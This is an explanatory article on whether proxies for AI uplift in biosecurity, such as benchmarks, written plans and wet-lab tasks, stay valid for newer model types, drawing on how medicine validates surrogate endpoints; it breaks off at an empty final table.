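# Whether uplift proxies validated on one generation of AI models hold for the next

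## What uplift proxies measure and what they stand for

In AI safety, uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI system over what the same person could achieve with other available tools. A chatbot that provides a published method therefore gives little uplift if a search engine finds the same method in a minute. AI companies and governments worry mostly about uplift in dangerous work, such as making a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or manipulating people on a large scale. Some writers use the word more loosely. The review article *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), for example, defines "capability uplift" as the ability of AI systems to do complex research faster and with less human expertise. The definition includes no comparison group.

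The most direct way to measure uplift would be to give the AI system to a random half of a trial's participants and count the successful attacks in each half. Nobody can run that trial, for ethical and legal reasons. Researchers also have no past cases to study. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted in early 2026 that no AI-assisted biological attack had happened yet.

Evaluators therefore use proxies, which are measurable outcomes that stand in for a real-world harm they cannot study directly, called the target harm. Surrogate endpoints in medicine serve the same purpose, for example a blood-pressure reading in place of a count of strokes. A proxy can be many steps removed from the target harm. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, said in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information out of a model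 is one small step. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, she said. Testing that whole path is very hard, so her team and others rely on what she called "snapshots" of parts of it.

### The ladder of proxies in biology

The snapshots form a rough ladder, from tests that involve no human user at all up to practical work in a laboratory.

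Benchmark questions are the proxy furthest from harm. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, usually with known answers, that the model works through by itself. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about identifying and fixing problems in laboratory experiments. Leading virologists averaged 22% on portions of it, while recent models score between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Another benchmark, LAB-Bench, covers literature searches, figures and tables, databases and faulty protocols. Evaluators can rerun a benchmark on every new model within days, but it becomes less useful as models improve. Models are close to saturating parts of LAB-Bench, meaning that their scores are becoming too high to distinguish one model from another, and *LABBench2* (2026) introduces a harder successor with more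 than 1,900 tasks. A model's score also may not show how well a novice would do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may fail to notice a wrong answer.

For expert-graded plans, human users write out how they would produce a dangerous agent, and graders mark the plans against a list of things a workable plan should contain. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a trial in which ten novices used a pre-release version of its Beam model and ten others used Kimi K3, a rival model already in public use. Both groups drafted a protocol for reconstructing a virus, which graders marked against 14 elements. Nobody tried the protocols out, so, as Reflection acknowledges, the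 marks don't measure laboratory skill, access to equipment or whether the steps would work in practice.

In silico tasks, which people do entirely on a computer and which usually have a checkable solution, test the user's competence more strictly. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours on problems from eight task sets. Some participants had large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) and others had only the internet. On one task set, the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with LLMs scored about 28% and novices without them about 5%. The same questions serve as two different proxies. A model's score when it answers alone reflects its knowledge, while the score of a novice using the model reflects how much of that knowledge reaches the user. Models working alone often outscored the novices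 using them, so a good deal of that knowledge didn't reach the user. It is debatable whether in silico tasks belong above written plans on the ladder, because a plan covers more of the route to a weapon, while a computer task checks a small piece of it more rigorously.

Wet-lab tasks, which people do by hand with physical materials, come closest to the target harm. Researchers use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work. In a 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices grew cells, assembled DNA and tried to produce a virus of a kind that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. A smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), uses the term "real uplift" for gains in practical skill, to distinguish them from gains in knowledge. Even wet-lab tasks differ considerably from the target harm. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped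 laboratory and a stock of reagents, and they split the work into separate tasks that participants never had to combine into one project. No such trial includes turning a virus into a weapon or releasing it.

Cyber security has a similar range of proxies, from question sets to exercises in which people attack a practice network. The harm they stand for is intrusion into real systems. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists a trial in which Meta had 62 internal volunteers attempt a hacking challenge, each serving as their own control, and found no significant uplift. A researcher interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) doubted whether such practice environments resemble real-world conditions closely enough for the results to matter.

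The usual proxy for persuasion is attitude change. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, discuss it with an AI system and rate their agreement again. The target harm is a change in what people do, such as how they vote, which a shift on a rating scale does not measure.

### The uplift ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a simple ratio as the main measure of uplift:

U = (performance of people with the AI system) / (performance of people without it)

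Suppose 100 novices attempt a laboratory task with only the internet and 10 succeed, while 25 of another 100 succeed with an AI system. The uplift ratio is 25/10 = 2.5. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio below 1 means people did worse with the system. The ratio has no units, so researchers can compare trials that score performance in different ways. But it doesn't show the starting level, so a rise from 10 to 25 successes per thousand gives the same 2.5 as a rise from 100 to 250, although the second adds ten times as many people who succeed.

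Zhang and colleagues report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the number. But the confidence interval given with it is for an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in each group. Accuracy was approximately 5% without LLMs and just over 17% with them, so the uplift ratio as defined above is closer to 3.4.

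If nobody in the unaided group succeeds, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this case as a "novel-capability flag", meaning that the system has enabled a person to do something they couldn't do before, and they want such cases to receive the closest scrutiny. That interpretation is sensible for someone who truly had no chance of succeeding unaided, but in a small trial a zero can also be luck. If 5% of unaided novices would succeed, a comparison group of ten will contain no successes about 60% of the time.

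An uplift ratio is also unstable when its denominator is close to zero, as the Beam trial shows. One participant in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85% of the group's combined score, so the combined score must have been about 66, or 6.6 per person. The other nine averaged about 1.1, so leaving that participant out would make any ratio with this group in the denominator about six times as large. Reflection says that the trial's result was not statistically significant. The comparison group also had an AI model, so the result measures what Beam adds over a rival system and cannot be compared with a ratio from a trial with an internet-only group.

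### Model generations and model types

An uplift ratio describes the effect of the models that people used in the trial. Those models may no longer be the newest by the time the trial ends. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted four launches of new frontier models during the 2025 laboratory trial. A model generation means a model and others released around the same time, but not their successors.

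Models also differ in how they can act, and a model type is a class of systems that can act in the same way. There are four types to keep apart:

- A chat assistant takes in text and returns text. The user does everything else.
- An image-reading model also accepts pictures, such as a photograph of a cell culture that looks unhealthy.
- A tool-using model can call on other software, for example a search engine or a program that analyses DNA sequences, and work the output into its answer.
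- An agent carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

In practice, a single model can appear as more than one of these types. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study could consult models including OpenAI's o4-mini. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in biology, researchers placed a version of o4-mini in software that let it take actions. It wrote and executed a protocol that a liquid-handling robot used to assemble DNA. The two studies used the same generation of model but differed in its access to the physical world.

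### Outdated estimates and changed relations

An uplift figure can mislead about a newer model for two separate reasons. The figure may be outdated, so that it was right for the older model but is wrong for the newer one, though the proxy may still be sound. Or the proxy–harm relation (how much, and in which direction, the target harm changes when the proxy does) may have changed.

As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 novices can pass a certain wet-lab task with the help of a chat assistant, and that one in twenty of those who pass could go on to complete the whole route to a weapon. That makes 5 dangerous people per 1,000. If a better chat assistant raises the number who pass to 300, and one in twenty of them could still complete the route, there are 15. The old pass rate is out of date, but someone who passes is still as likely to be able to complete the route as before.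 Now suppose instead that an agent takes over much of the design and planning that follows the task. The number who pass stays at 100, but one in five of them can now complete the route, so the number of dangerous people quadruples from 5 to 20 with no change in the proxy.

The 2025 trial suggests how an estimate could become outdated. SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. Novices were therefore held back by the models' errors as well as by their own lack of hands-on knowledge. A more accurate model could raise the pass rate even if the tasks still required the same skills.

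Agents are the more likely cause of a change in how proxy scores relate to uplift. A chat assistant leaves the design work to its user, but an agent with the same score on a knowledge test may do some of that work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that LLM-based agents can increasingly carry out some biological design workflows on their own. The relation can also weaken. A few participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found test questions posted in full online, and a model that had learned the answers from such pages would score higher without being more dangerous.

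Rerunning the trial with the new model corrects an outdated estimate. It does not detect a change in the relation between the proxy and the target harm, because in the invented case above the second trial would produce the same 100 passes per 1,000 as the first. To detect that change, researchers would need a measurement closer to the target harm.

### What "validated" can mean

Researchers can check a proxy low on the ladder against one higher up. *ABC-Bench* did this on a small scale, using a real robot to confirm that a model could do one of the benchmark's tasks outside the computer. METR suggests running large randomised trials about twice a year to validate the benchmarks that developers use in between. In both cases, "validated" means that a cheaper measure agrees with a more realistic one.

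It cannot yet mean more than that in biology, because as of October 2026 no published study appears to have checked any proxy on the ladder against the target harm. METR says nobody knows whether randomised trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effects of AI in biology. The trials could underestimate these effects because participants are slow to learn to use the models well, or because outsiders need months to build useful tools on top of a new model.

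Vaccaro and colleagues have proposed a formal procedure for validating proxies. Researchers would measure uplift on many pairs of tasks, each consisting of a safe proxy and a more worrying target, and score how similar the two tasks are on features such as complexity and required expertise. They would then estimate how the chance that a proxy is valid depends on the similarity S:

P(valid | S) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁S))

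A proxy is "valid" here if uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target have a correlation of at least 0.25. This is a low bar, because at 0.25 the proxy accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the target. In the paper's worked example, the proxy is designing a protocol for a benign protein, and the target is drafting a plan to acquire dual-use materials, which is still well short of an attack. The similarity between the two is 0.78, which gives a 0.88 probability that the proxy is valid. However, the paper states that the values used in the calculation, β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59, were assumed for illustration. With those values, even a proxy with a similarity of zero would have a 68% chance of being valid, so the example shows how the calculation works but isn't evidence that any actual proxy is valid.

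For now, people rely on judgement for the last step, inferring harm from wet-lab results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The respondents predicted the results of the 2025 trial, then reconsidered their estimates of biological risk after learning the results. According to METR, the trial surprised most of the domain experts and superforecasters, and several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat.

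## How medicine validates surrogate endpoints, and when validity is limited to a drug class

Medical researchers can check their proxies more easily than AI evaluators can. They use surrogate endpoints in place of outcomes such as deaths or broken hips because a trial that waits for those outcomes can take many years. But some trials do count them, so researchers have been able to compare the surrogates with the real outcomes, and they have found surrogates that worked for one group of drugs and failed for another.

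The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts two grades of surrogate endpoint for drug approval (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022, *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints*). A validated surrogate has clinical data showing that it predicts a benefit to patients, and it can support ordinary approval. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a good biological rationale but weaker clinical data. It can support accelerated approval, after which the FDA has required companies to run trials to confirm the benefit.

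A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is not enough for either grade. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, give the example of cancer patients whose tumours shrink during treatment, who live longer than patients whose tumours don't. The shrinkage may have prolonged their lives, or they may have responded to the drug and lived longer because they were stronger to begin with. In the second case, a drug that shrinks more tumours wouldn't necessarily prolong anyone's life. Statisticians have developed two main tests that go beyond correlation.

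### Prentice's criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed his test in 1989. Let Z be the treatment a patient receives, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. S has to be correlated with T, and it also has to capture the whole effect of the treatment on T:

f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

The left side is the distribution of outcomes among patients with a given surrogate value and treatment, and the right side is the distribution among all patients with that surrogate value, whatever their treatment. If the two are equal, a doctor who knows a patient's surrogate value can't predict the outcome any better by also knowing the treatment.

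Suppose that 20% of patients with a high level of some blood marker die, compared with 10% of those with a low level. Without treatment, 80 patients in 100 have a high level, so 16 + 2 = 18 die. A drug reduces the number with a high level to 40. If the drug affects the risk of death only through the marker, 8 + 6 = 14 patients die. But if the drug also damages the heart and adds five percentage points to the risk of death at either level, 10 + 9 = 19 die, one more than without treatment. The drug then increases deaths even though it improves the marker, and the marker still predicts death among both treated and untreated patients.

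Something similar happened in the Normal Hematocrit Trial of 1,233 patients with kidney failure. These patients have a low hematocrit, the percentage of blood volume taken up by red cells. The trial compared a standard dose of Epogen, a drug that stimulates red-cell production, with a high dose. Across both groups, patients with a hematocrit 10 points higher had a 30% lower risk of death. In a talk summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), the biostatistician Thomas Fleming said the high dose had raised hematocrit by nearly 10 points on average, so one would have expected at least 25% fewer deaths. Instead, the rate of death or heart attack was 30% higher in the high-dose group, an increase that Fleming and Powers put at 38 patients. They attribute the harm partly to blood clots, which hematocrit does not measure.

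Prentice's second condition is very hard to establish, because researchers would need to know every important route by which the disease and the drug affect the patient. Statistics can't fully make up for gaps in that knowledge, because a trial measures only the drug's net effect. Fleming described a hypothetical diabetes drug that reduces heart attacks by exactly as much as its effect on blood sugar would predict. The trial would look the same if the drug also had an unmeasured benefit and an unmeasured harm that cancelled out.

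### Comparing effects across many trials

Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues developed an approach in 2000 that treats each trial, instead of each patient, as a data point. A trial that measures both the surrogate and the outcome gives two numbers: the drug's effect on the surrogate, x, and its effect on the outcome, y. Researchers plot these for many trials and fit a line:

yᵢ = a + b·xᵢ + eᵢ

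Here i is the trial and e is the distance between the trial's result and the line. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly, and 0 means it does not help predict it at all. *Uncertainty in the Bayesian meta-analysis of normally distributed surrogate endpoints* distinguishes this relation between treatment effects from the correlation between surrogate and outcome in individual patients, and requires evidence of both.

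Six invented trials of drugs that lower a blood marker show the calculation:

| Trial | Fall in marker (points) | Actual reduction in heart attacks (%) | Reduction predicted by the line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| D | 8 | 18 | 16 |
| E | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| F | 12 | 26 | 24 |

The best-fitting line predicts a 2% reduction in heart attacks for each point the marker falls. The squared differences between the actual and predicted reductions add up to 48, and those between the actual reductions and their average, 14%, add up to 328. So R² = 1 − 48/328 = 0.85.

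A high R² doesn't tell a company how large an effect on the marker its new drug needs. The surrogate threshold effect does. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the 95% prediction interval for the outcome excludes zero. For a new trial in which the marker falls by x points, that interval is approximately

2x ± 9.6 · √(7/6 + (x − 7)²/70)

The 9.6 depends on how widely the six trials scatter around the line and on there being only six of them. The lower end of the interval reaches zero at x = 5.3, which is the surrogate threshold effect. If a drug lowers the marker by 4 points, the prediction is 8% fewer heart attacks, but the interval runs from a 3% increase to a 19% reduction. If a drug lowers it by 9 points, the interval is a reduction of between 7% and 29%, so researchers can expect some benefit. With the same scatter and a very large number of trials, the threshold would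 drop to about 3.4 points. (Real analyses also allow for the uncertainty in each trial's own results, which this example ignores.)

Researchers often describe an R² of 0.65 or more as strong, according to the think tank IFP. Diastolic blood pressure is an accepted surrogate for stroke, yet IFP puts its R² at 0.58. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a far lower minimum for AI proxies, although they compare pairs of tasks rather than trials.

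Blood pressure is among the best-tested surrogates. Fleming and Powers describe an analysis presented to an FDA committee in 2005 that drew on studies of 500,000 patients in total. It had to be that large because the researchers examined five classes of drug separately, including diuretics, beta-blockers and calcium channel blockers. Each class could have had side effects on the heart that would not show up in a blood-pressure reading. The effect on blood pressure predicted the effect on strokes very well, on heart attacks and deaths less well, and on heart failure poorly.

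Even a near-perfect R² describes only the drugs in the trials. If a drug from a new class lowers the invented marker by 10 points, the line predicts a 20% reduction in heart attacks, with an interval from 9% to 31%. That interval accounts for the scatter among the six earlier trials, but if the new drug raises blood pressure and none of the earlier ones did, it does not account for that effect.

### Why a correlated surrogate can mislead

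Some surrogates are not on the causal pathway from disease to outcome. For example, HIV-positive women with low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to pass the virus to their babies. But raising the count with the drug interleukin-2 late in pregnancy wouldn't protect the baby. The amount of virus in the mother's blood determines both her CD4 count and the risk of transmission, so a treatment has to reduce the amount of virus.

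Other surrogates lie on only one of several causal pathways, so they can make a useful drug look useless. In a trial for chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder in children, gamma-interferon reduced serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on how well the children's cells killed bacteria, which the researchers had considered using as the main endpoint. Such surrogates can also rank two treatments in the wrong order. In a Swedish trial of whooping cough vaccines, one vaccine reduced cases by 85% and another by 58%, yet the less effective vaccine produced stronger responses on two leading antibody measures. Fleming and Powers think the better vaccine probably worked through additional immune responses to other parts of the bacterium.

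A surrogate on the main pathway can still mislead if nobody knows how large or lasting the effect must be to change the outcome. Reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, restored normal blood flow within an hour in 51% of heart attack patients, against 37% for an older drug, alteplase. In a later trial with 15,000 patients, 7.43% of those on reteplase and 7.22% of those on alteplase died within 30 days. Researchers who went back to the first trial noticed that reteplase had been slower in the first half hour.

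Finally, the drug may have what Fleming and Powers call off-target effects, which bypass the surrogate and affect the outcome through an unrelated mechanism. Such bypass effects are the main reason to doubt that a surrogate will carry over to a new kind of drug, because a drug that works differently is also likely to have different side effects. The same concern applies to a new type of AI model, which may help its user in ways that an established test doesn't measure.

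### Antiarrhythmic drugs and cholesterol

Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death. By the late 1980s, doctors were prescribing encainide and flecainide, which suppress irregular beats, to more than a quarter of a million Americans a year. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared the two drugs with placebo in patients whose irregular beats had already responded to treatment. Its 1991 report covered 1,498 patients, split almost equally between the drugs and placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 taking placebo, a death rate about 2.4 times as high. (Fleming and Powers describe it as a tripling.) This is a clear case of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate correlated with the outcome but makes the outcome worse.

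CAST concerned drugs that nobody had properly tested for their effect on deaths. Torcetrapib is more relevant to the question of drug classes because it followed the success of statins. Statins lower LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in arteries, and large trials had shown that they also prevent heart attacks and deaths. Torcetrapib instead blocked CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. This raised HDL cholesterol, which is higher in people with less heart disease. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 patients took the statin atorvastatin either alone or with torcetrapib. Torcetrapib raised HDL by about 72% and lowered LDL by about 25%, both desired changes. But 93 patients died in the torcetrapib group and 59 in the atorvastatin-only group, and the investigators stopped the trial early. Fleming and Powers suggest that torcetrapib raised blood pressure by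 acting on the hormone system that regulates it. They criticise the development strategy for assuming that a surrogate validated with statins would also be valid for a drug with different side effects.

Anacetrapib blocks the same protein as torcetrapib, CETP, but doesn't have the same effect on blood pressure. In the REVEAL trial, published in 2017, 10.8% of patients who took anacetrapib had a major coronary event over about four years, against 11.8% on placebo. This modest benefit was roughly what the fall in harmful cholesterol would have predicted, even though HDL had doubled. Two drugs in one class therefore gave opposite results, so it isn't quite right to conclude from torcetrapib's failure that the surrogate was invalid for CETP inhibitors in general. Drug class was only a rough guide to the effects each drug had on patients other than through the surrogate.

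LDL cholesterol has been a more reliable surrogate across drug classes than HDL, although its early record was poor. Fleming cited a meta-analysis of 50 trials in which older treatments, including diets, hormones and fibrates, lowered LDL by about 10%. Fewer patients died of heart disease but more died of other causes, and overall survival didn't change. Statins lowered LDL by about 30%, and with reductions of that size a relation with survival began to appear.

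Two later types of drug tested the relation further. Ezetimibe reduces the absorption of cholesterol from the gut. In the IMPROVE-IT trial, 18,144 patients took a statin with either ezetimibe or placebo, and over seven years 32.7% of the ezetimibe group and 34.7% of the placebo group had a major cardiovascular event. This was about the benefit the statin trials would predict from the additional fall in LDL. Fleming and Powers had pointed to signs of more cancer deaths in three earlier trials, but IMPROVE-IT, published in 2015, found no increase in cancer. PCSK9 inhibitors help the liver remove LDL from the blood. In the FOURIER trial of 27,564 patients, the PCSK9 inhibitor evolocumab lowered LDL by 59% and also reduced the share of patients with a major cardiovascular event, from 11.3% to 9.8% in about two years, though it did not reduce deaths over that period.

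LDL has predicted cardiovascular events for drugs that work in three different ways, which is good evidence that the relation isn't specific to statins. But torcetrapib also lowered LDL by a quarter, and more people died. At the Institute of Medicine forum, a participant asked Fleming whether testing many different kinds of drug would solve the problem. He replied that consistent results across diverse mechanisms would support a surrogate, but that lipids had seemed to have such support until the torcetrapib results. Success with several mechanisms makes failure with the next one less likely but doesn't rule it out.

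### How far the FDA ties surrogates to mechanisms

The FDA's official position is close to Fleming's. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* comes with a warning that acceptability depends on the disease, the patients, the drug's mechanism of action and the treatments already available. A surrogate that suits one development programme may not suit another. The table has a column for the mechanism, and some rows carry the label "mechanism agnostic", which means that the surrogate isn't tied to a particular causal pathway. Counting the rows gives the following:

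| Part of the table | Rows | Specific entry for mechanism | Mechanism agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, other than cancer | 115 | 105 | 10 |
| Adults, cancer | 21 | 6 | 15 |
| Children, other than cancer | 78 | 75 | 3 |
| Children, cancer | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 221 | 188 | 33 |

About 85% of the rows have a specific entry, although two of those entries state only that the mechanism is uncertain. This seems to support the claim that validity belongs to a drug class, but less strongly than the percentage suggests, because many of the entries are very broad. The mechanism listed for LDL cholesterol in adults is "lipid-lowering", which would cover torcetrapib as well as statins. For blood sugar in type 2 diabetes it is "glucose-lowering", which would cover rosiglitazone, which lowered blood sugar but appeared in later trials to raise the risk of heart attacks.

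The column also wasn't designed to mark the limits of validity. Agyeman and colleagues, who work at the FDA, explain that the agency couldn't list drug names, partly because some drugs were still in development, and listed mechanisms instead. An entry of "bisphosphonate" therefore means that the FDA has accepted the surrogate for bisphosphonates, not that anyone has tried it on other drugs and found that it fails. Surrogates that failed outright don't appear, because the FDA leaves out those it no longer accepts.

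The 33 mechanism-agnostic rows also need careful interpretation. Twenty of them concern cancer, where most surrogates measure whether tumours shrink, return or grow. Agyeman and colleagues say the FDA uses the label where drugs with many different mechanisms can act on the same disease pathway, and drugs can attack a tumour in many ways. The label doesn't mean the evidence is strong. For instance, the disappearance of all visible cancer from breast tissue after treatment is mechanism agnostic, but the FDA accepts it only for accelerated approval. Blood pressure is the best example of a surrogate whose general use is justified, because researchers had checked it class by class.

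### The evidence behind accepted surrogates

A surrogate can be in the FDA's table without published evidence from many trials. Joshua Wallach and colleagues looked for such evidence on 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer in a *JAMA* review, *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024). They searched the literature up to March 2023 for meta-analyses of clinical trials that related a treatment's effect on the surrogate to its effect on an outcome that matters to patients.

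They found no meta-analyses for 22 of the 37 surrogates (59%), according to Craven (2024) in *Study: Many non-oncologic surrogate markers lack meta-analyses*. The other 15 had 54 meta-analyses, covering 109 pairs of surrogate and outcome. An R² or similar coefficient was available for 59 of those pairs, and only 10 of the 59 had high-strength evidence. Craven reports that the review covered 21 diseases, while Emory University, where Wallach worked, reports 32.

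A surrogate that lacks a meta-analysis may still be valid. The FDA may have unpublished data, and a few surrogates are so close to the disease that a large statistical study would add little. Joseph Ross, the review's senior author, told Craven that some surrogates are strong, such as FEV1 (the volume of air a person can breathe out in one second) for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. But twelve years earlier, Fleming and Powers had put FEV1 in the lowest of their four categories, as a measure correlated with patients' health but not established as a surrogate. Ross wants the FDA to publish a summary of the evidence for each surrogate, or to state that no studies are available.

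### Bone mineral density

Bone mineral density (BMD) is the strongest example of a surrogate endpoint that doesn't need separate validation for each drug class. People with osteoporosis have low BMD and break bones easily. A trial that measures fractures typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants and can cost more than $500 million, according to IFP. A trial that measures BMD instead might need 500 to 1,000.

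BMD had already failed once as a surrogate, when a trial in the 1990s found that fluoride increased patients' bone density without reducing their fractures. Later research showed that fluoride changes the chemical composition of bone and makes it denser but more brittle. From the mid-1990s, companies generally again had to show an effect on fractures.

In 2013 Mary Bouxsein, a Harvard professor of orthopaedic surgery, and other academics founded SABRE, a project to test BMD properly as a surrogate for fractures. They collected data on 160,000 patients in 52 randomised trials from about 15 companies, according to *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025) from the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research, whose members led the project. Drugs that increased BMD more also prevented more fractures. For spinal fractures and for non-spinal fractures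 generally, at least one BMD measure had a trial-level R² above 0.65. The R² for hip fractures was lower because they are rarer. Their surrogate threshold effect was a 3.18% increase in hip BMD, and only drugs that had already proved effective in large trials exceeded it.

The relation also held across different kinds of drug. Nearly all osteoporosis drugs either slow the breakdown of bone or stimulate the growth of new bone, and each group contains several classes. Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* that changes in hip BMD can serve as a surrogate endpoint across drugs with different mechanisms of action. In December 2025 the FDA accepted the percentage change in hip BMD after 24 months as a validated surrogate for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. Its announcement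 (FDA, 2025) does not specify a drug mechanism.

This allows much wider use of BMD than the surrogate table does. The table lists BMD only for men and for patients with steroid-induced osteoporosis, only for a few named drug classes, and only after a drug has prevented spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. But fluoride shows that mechanism still matters, because a drug that made bone dense and brittle could meet the new BMD standard without preventing any fractures. IFP argues that such a drug would no longer reach human trials, because developers must first show in animals that higher density makes the bones stronger. If so, developers still check the mechanism, but they now do it before the trial that uses the surrogate.

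The SABRE result has two other limits. *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* points out that the result concerns differences between groups in a trial, so a patient whose own BMD rises can't infer that she will avoid a fracture. BMD also doesn't measure harm elsewhere in the body. Merck tested its osteoporosis drug odanacatib on more than 16,000 women and found that it worked, but abandoned it because it increased the risk of stroke, an increase that a trial with 500 participants might well have missed.

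The FDA's decision came twelve years after SABRE was founded, even though doctors had used BMD since the 1980s and every necessary trial already existed. Collecting data took most of the first five years. IFP reports that results were scattered across companies, that some datasets had changed owner through mergers or licensing, and that each transfer required legal negotiation. The academics did the work alongside their other duties on a total budget of about $2 million. Companies had little reason to pay more, because their competitors would benefit equally from a validated surrogate.

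The regulatory stage took another seven years. SABRE sent the FDA a letter of intent in 2018. It submitted its full qualification plan in November 2023 (ASBMR, 2023). In March 2024 the FDA promised a ruling within ten months (ASBMR, 2024), but the decision came almost a year after that deadline. No earlier project had got a surrogate through this FDA programme.

SABRE could use old trials because a pill tested in the 1990s affects bone the same way today. Uplift trials of AI models become outdated much faster. A collection of 52 built up over a decade would include many models that people no longer use, and probably several types of model.

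## Conditions under which a proxy keeps its meaning for a new type of model

Evaluators who have used a proxy on chat assistants and now have to assess an agent are in much the same position as a drug company whose surrogate worked for statins and whose new drug works differently. A simple equation separates the ways in which the old relation between proxy and harm could fail. For a model of type m,

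yₘ = bₘ · xₘ + dₘ

Here xₘ is the system's effect on the proxy, such as the increase in the share of novices who pass a laboratory task, and yₘ is its effect on the target harm. The slope, bₘ, is how much the harm increases for each unit of xₘ. The bypass effect, dₘ, is the harm the system adds without changing the proxy result.

The proxy carries over to a new type of model only if someone who passes the test with the new system is about as likely to go on to cause harm as someone who passed with the old one. A new system could raise that likelihood by helping with later steps, or lower it by getting people through the test who don't know what to do next.

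The bypass effect also has to stay small compared with the amount of harm that would change a decision. Prentice's criterion amounts to assuming that it is zero. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, point out that this assumption rules out both a direct effect on the outcome and an effect through any unmeasured variable. They consider it more plausible for several relevant measures together than for a single one. An evaluator who tests planning, computer work and laboratory skill therefore leaves less room for a bypass effect than one who uses only a question set.

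It can be hard to tell a bypass effect from a change in the slope. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, an article on cancer trials, describes a drug whose risk of lethal toxicity increases in proportion to the benefit it brings through the surrogate, so a better surrogate result might not mean longer survival. Similarly, if more capable models help more with both the test and everything after it, the two effects grow together.

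The users and their other tools have to be comparable too. Knowlton and Parast (2025), in *Assessing Surrogate Heterogeneity in Real World Data Using Meta-Learners*, warn that a surrogate can replace the outcome well for some people but poorly for others, which is a problem if a later study uses it for the second group. Most uplift trials in biology recruit novices, and their results may not apply to trained biologists. Users' other tools matter because they set the baseline against which uplift is measured.

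### An invented example with three stages

Suppose a harmful task has three stages, and a person has to pass all of them. Without AI, the person passes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The stages are independent, meaning that people who pass one are no more likely than anyone else to pass the next, so the chance of completing the task is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. Evaluators can measure only stage one, which they use as their proxy.

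| System | Stage one | Stage two | Stage three | Overall success | Proxy ratio | Overall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| Chat assistant | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.072 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Tool-using model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.144 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Agent with automated equipment | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.432 | 1.8 | 10.8 |

For the chat assistant, the uplift ratio on the proxy equals the uplift ratio for the whole task. The agent makes success on the whole task 10.8 times as likely, but its proxy ratio is still 1.8. Evaluators who had somehow confirmed that the two ratios were equal for the chat assistant might trust the proxy and assume that the same held for the agent. They would then estimate the agent's users' chance of success at 0.072, one sixth of the true figure.

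The difference comes from the slope and the bypass effect in the equation. The slope is the chance that someone who has passed stage one completes the rest, which is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 with the chat assistant and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with the agent. The bypass effect is what the system would add if it gave no help at stage one. With the agent, the chance of success would then rise from 0.04 to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24, an increase of 0.20.

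| System | Slope | Effect on proxy | Effect through proxy | Bypass effect | Total effect | Share through proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
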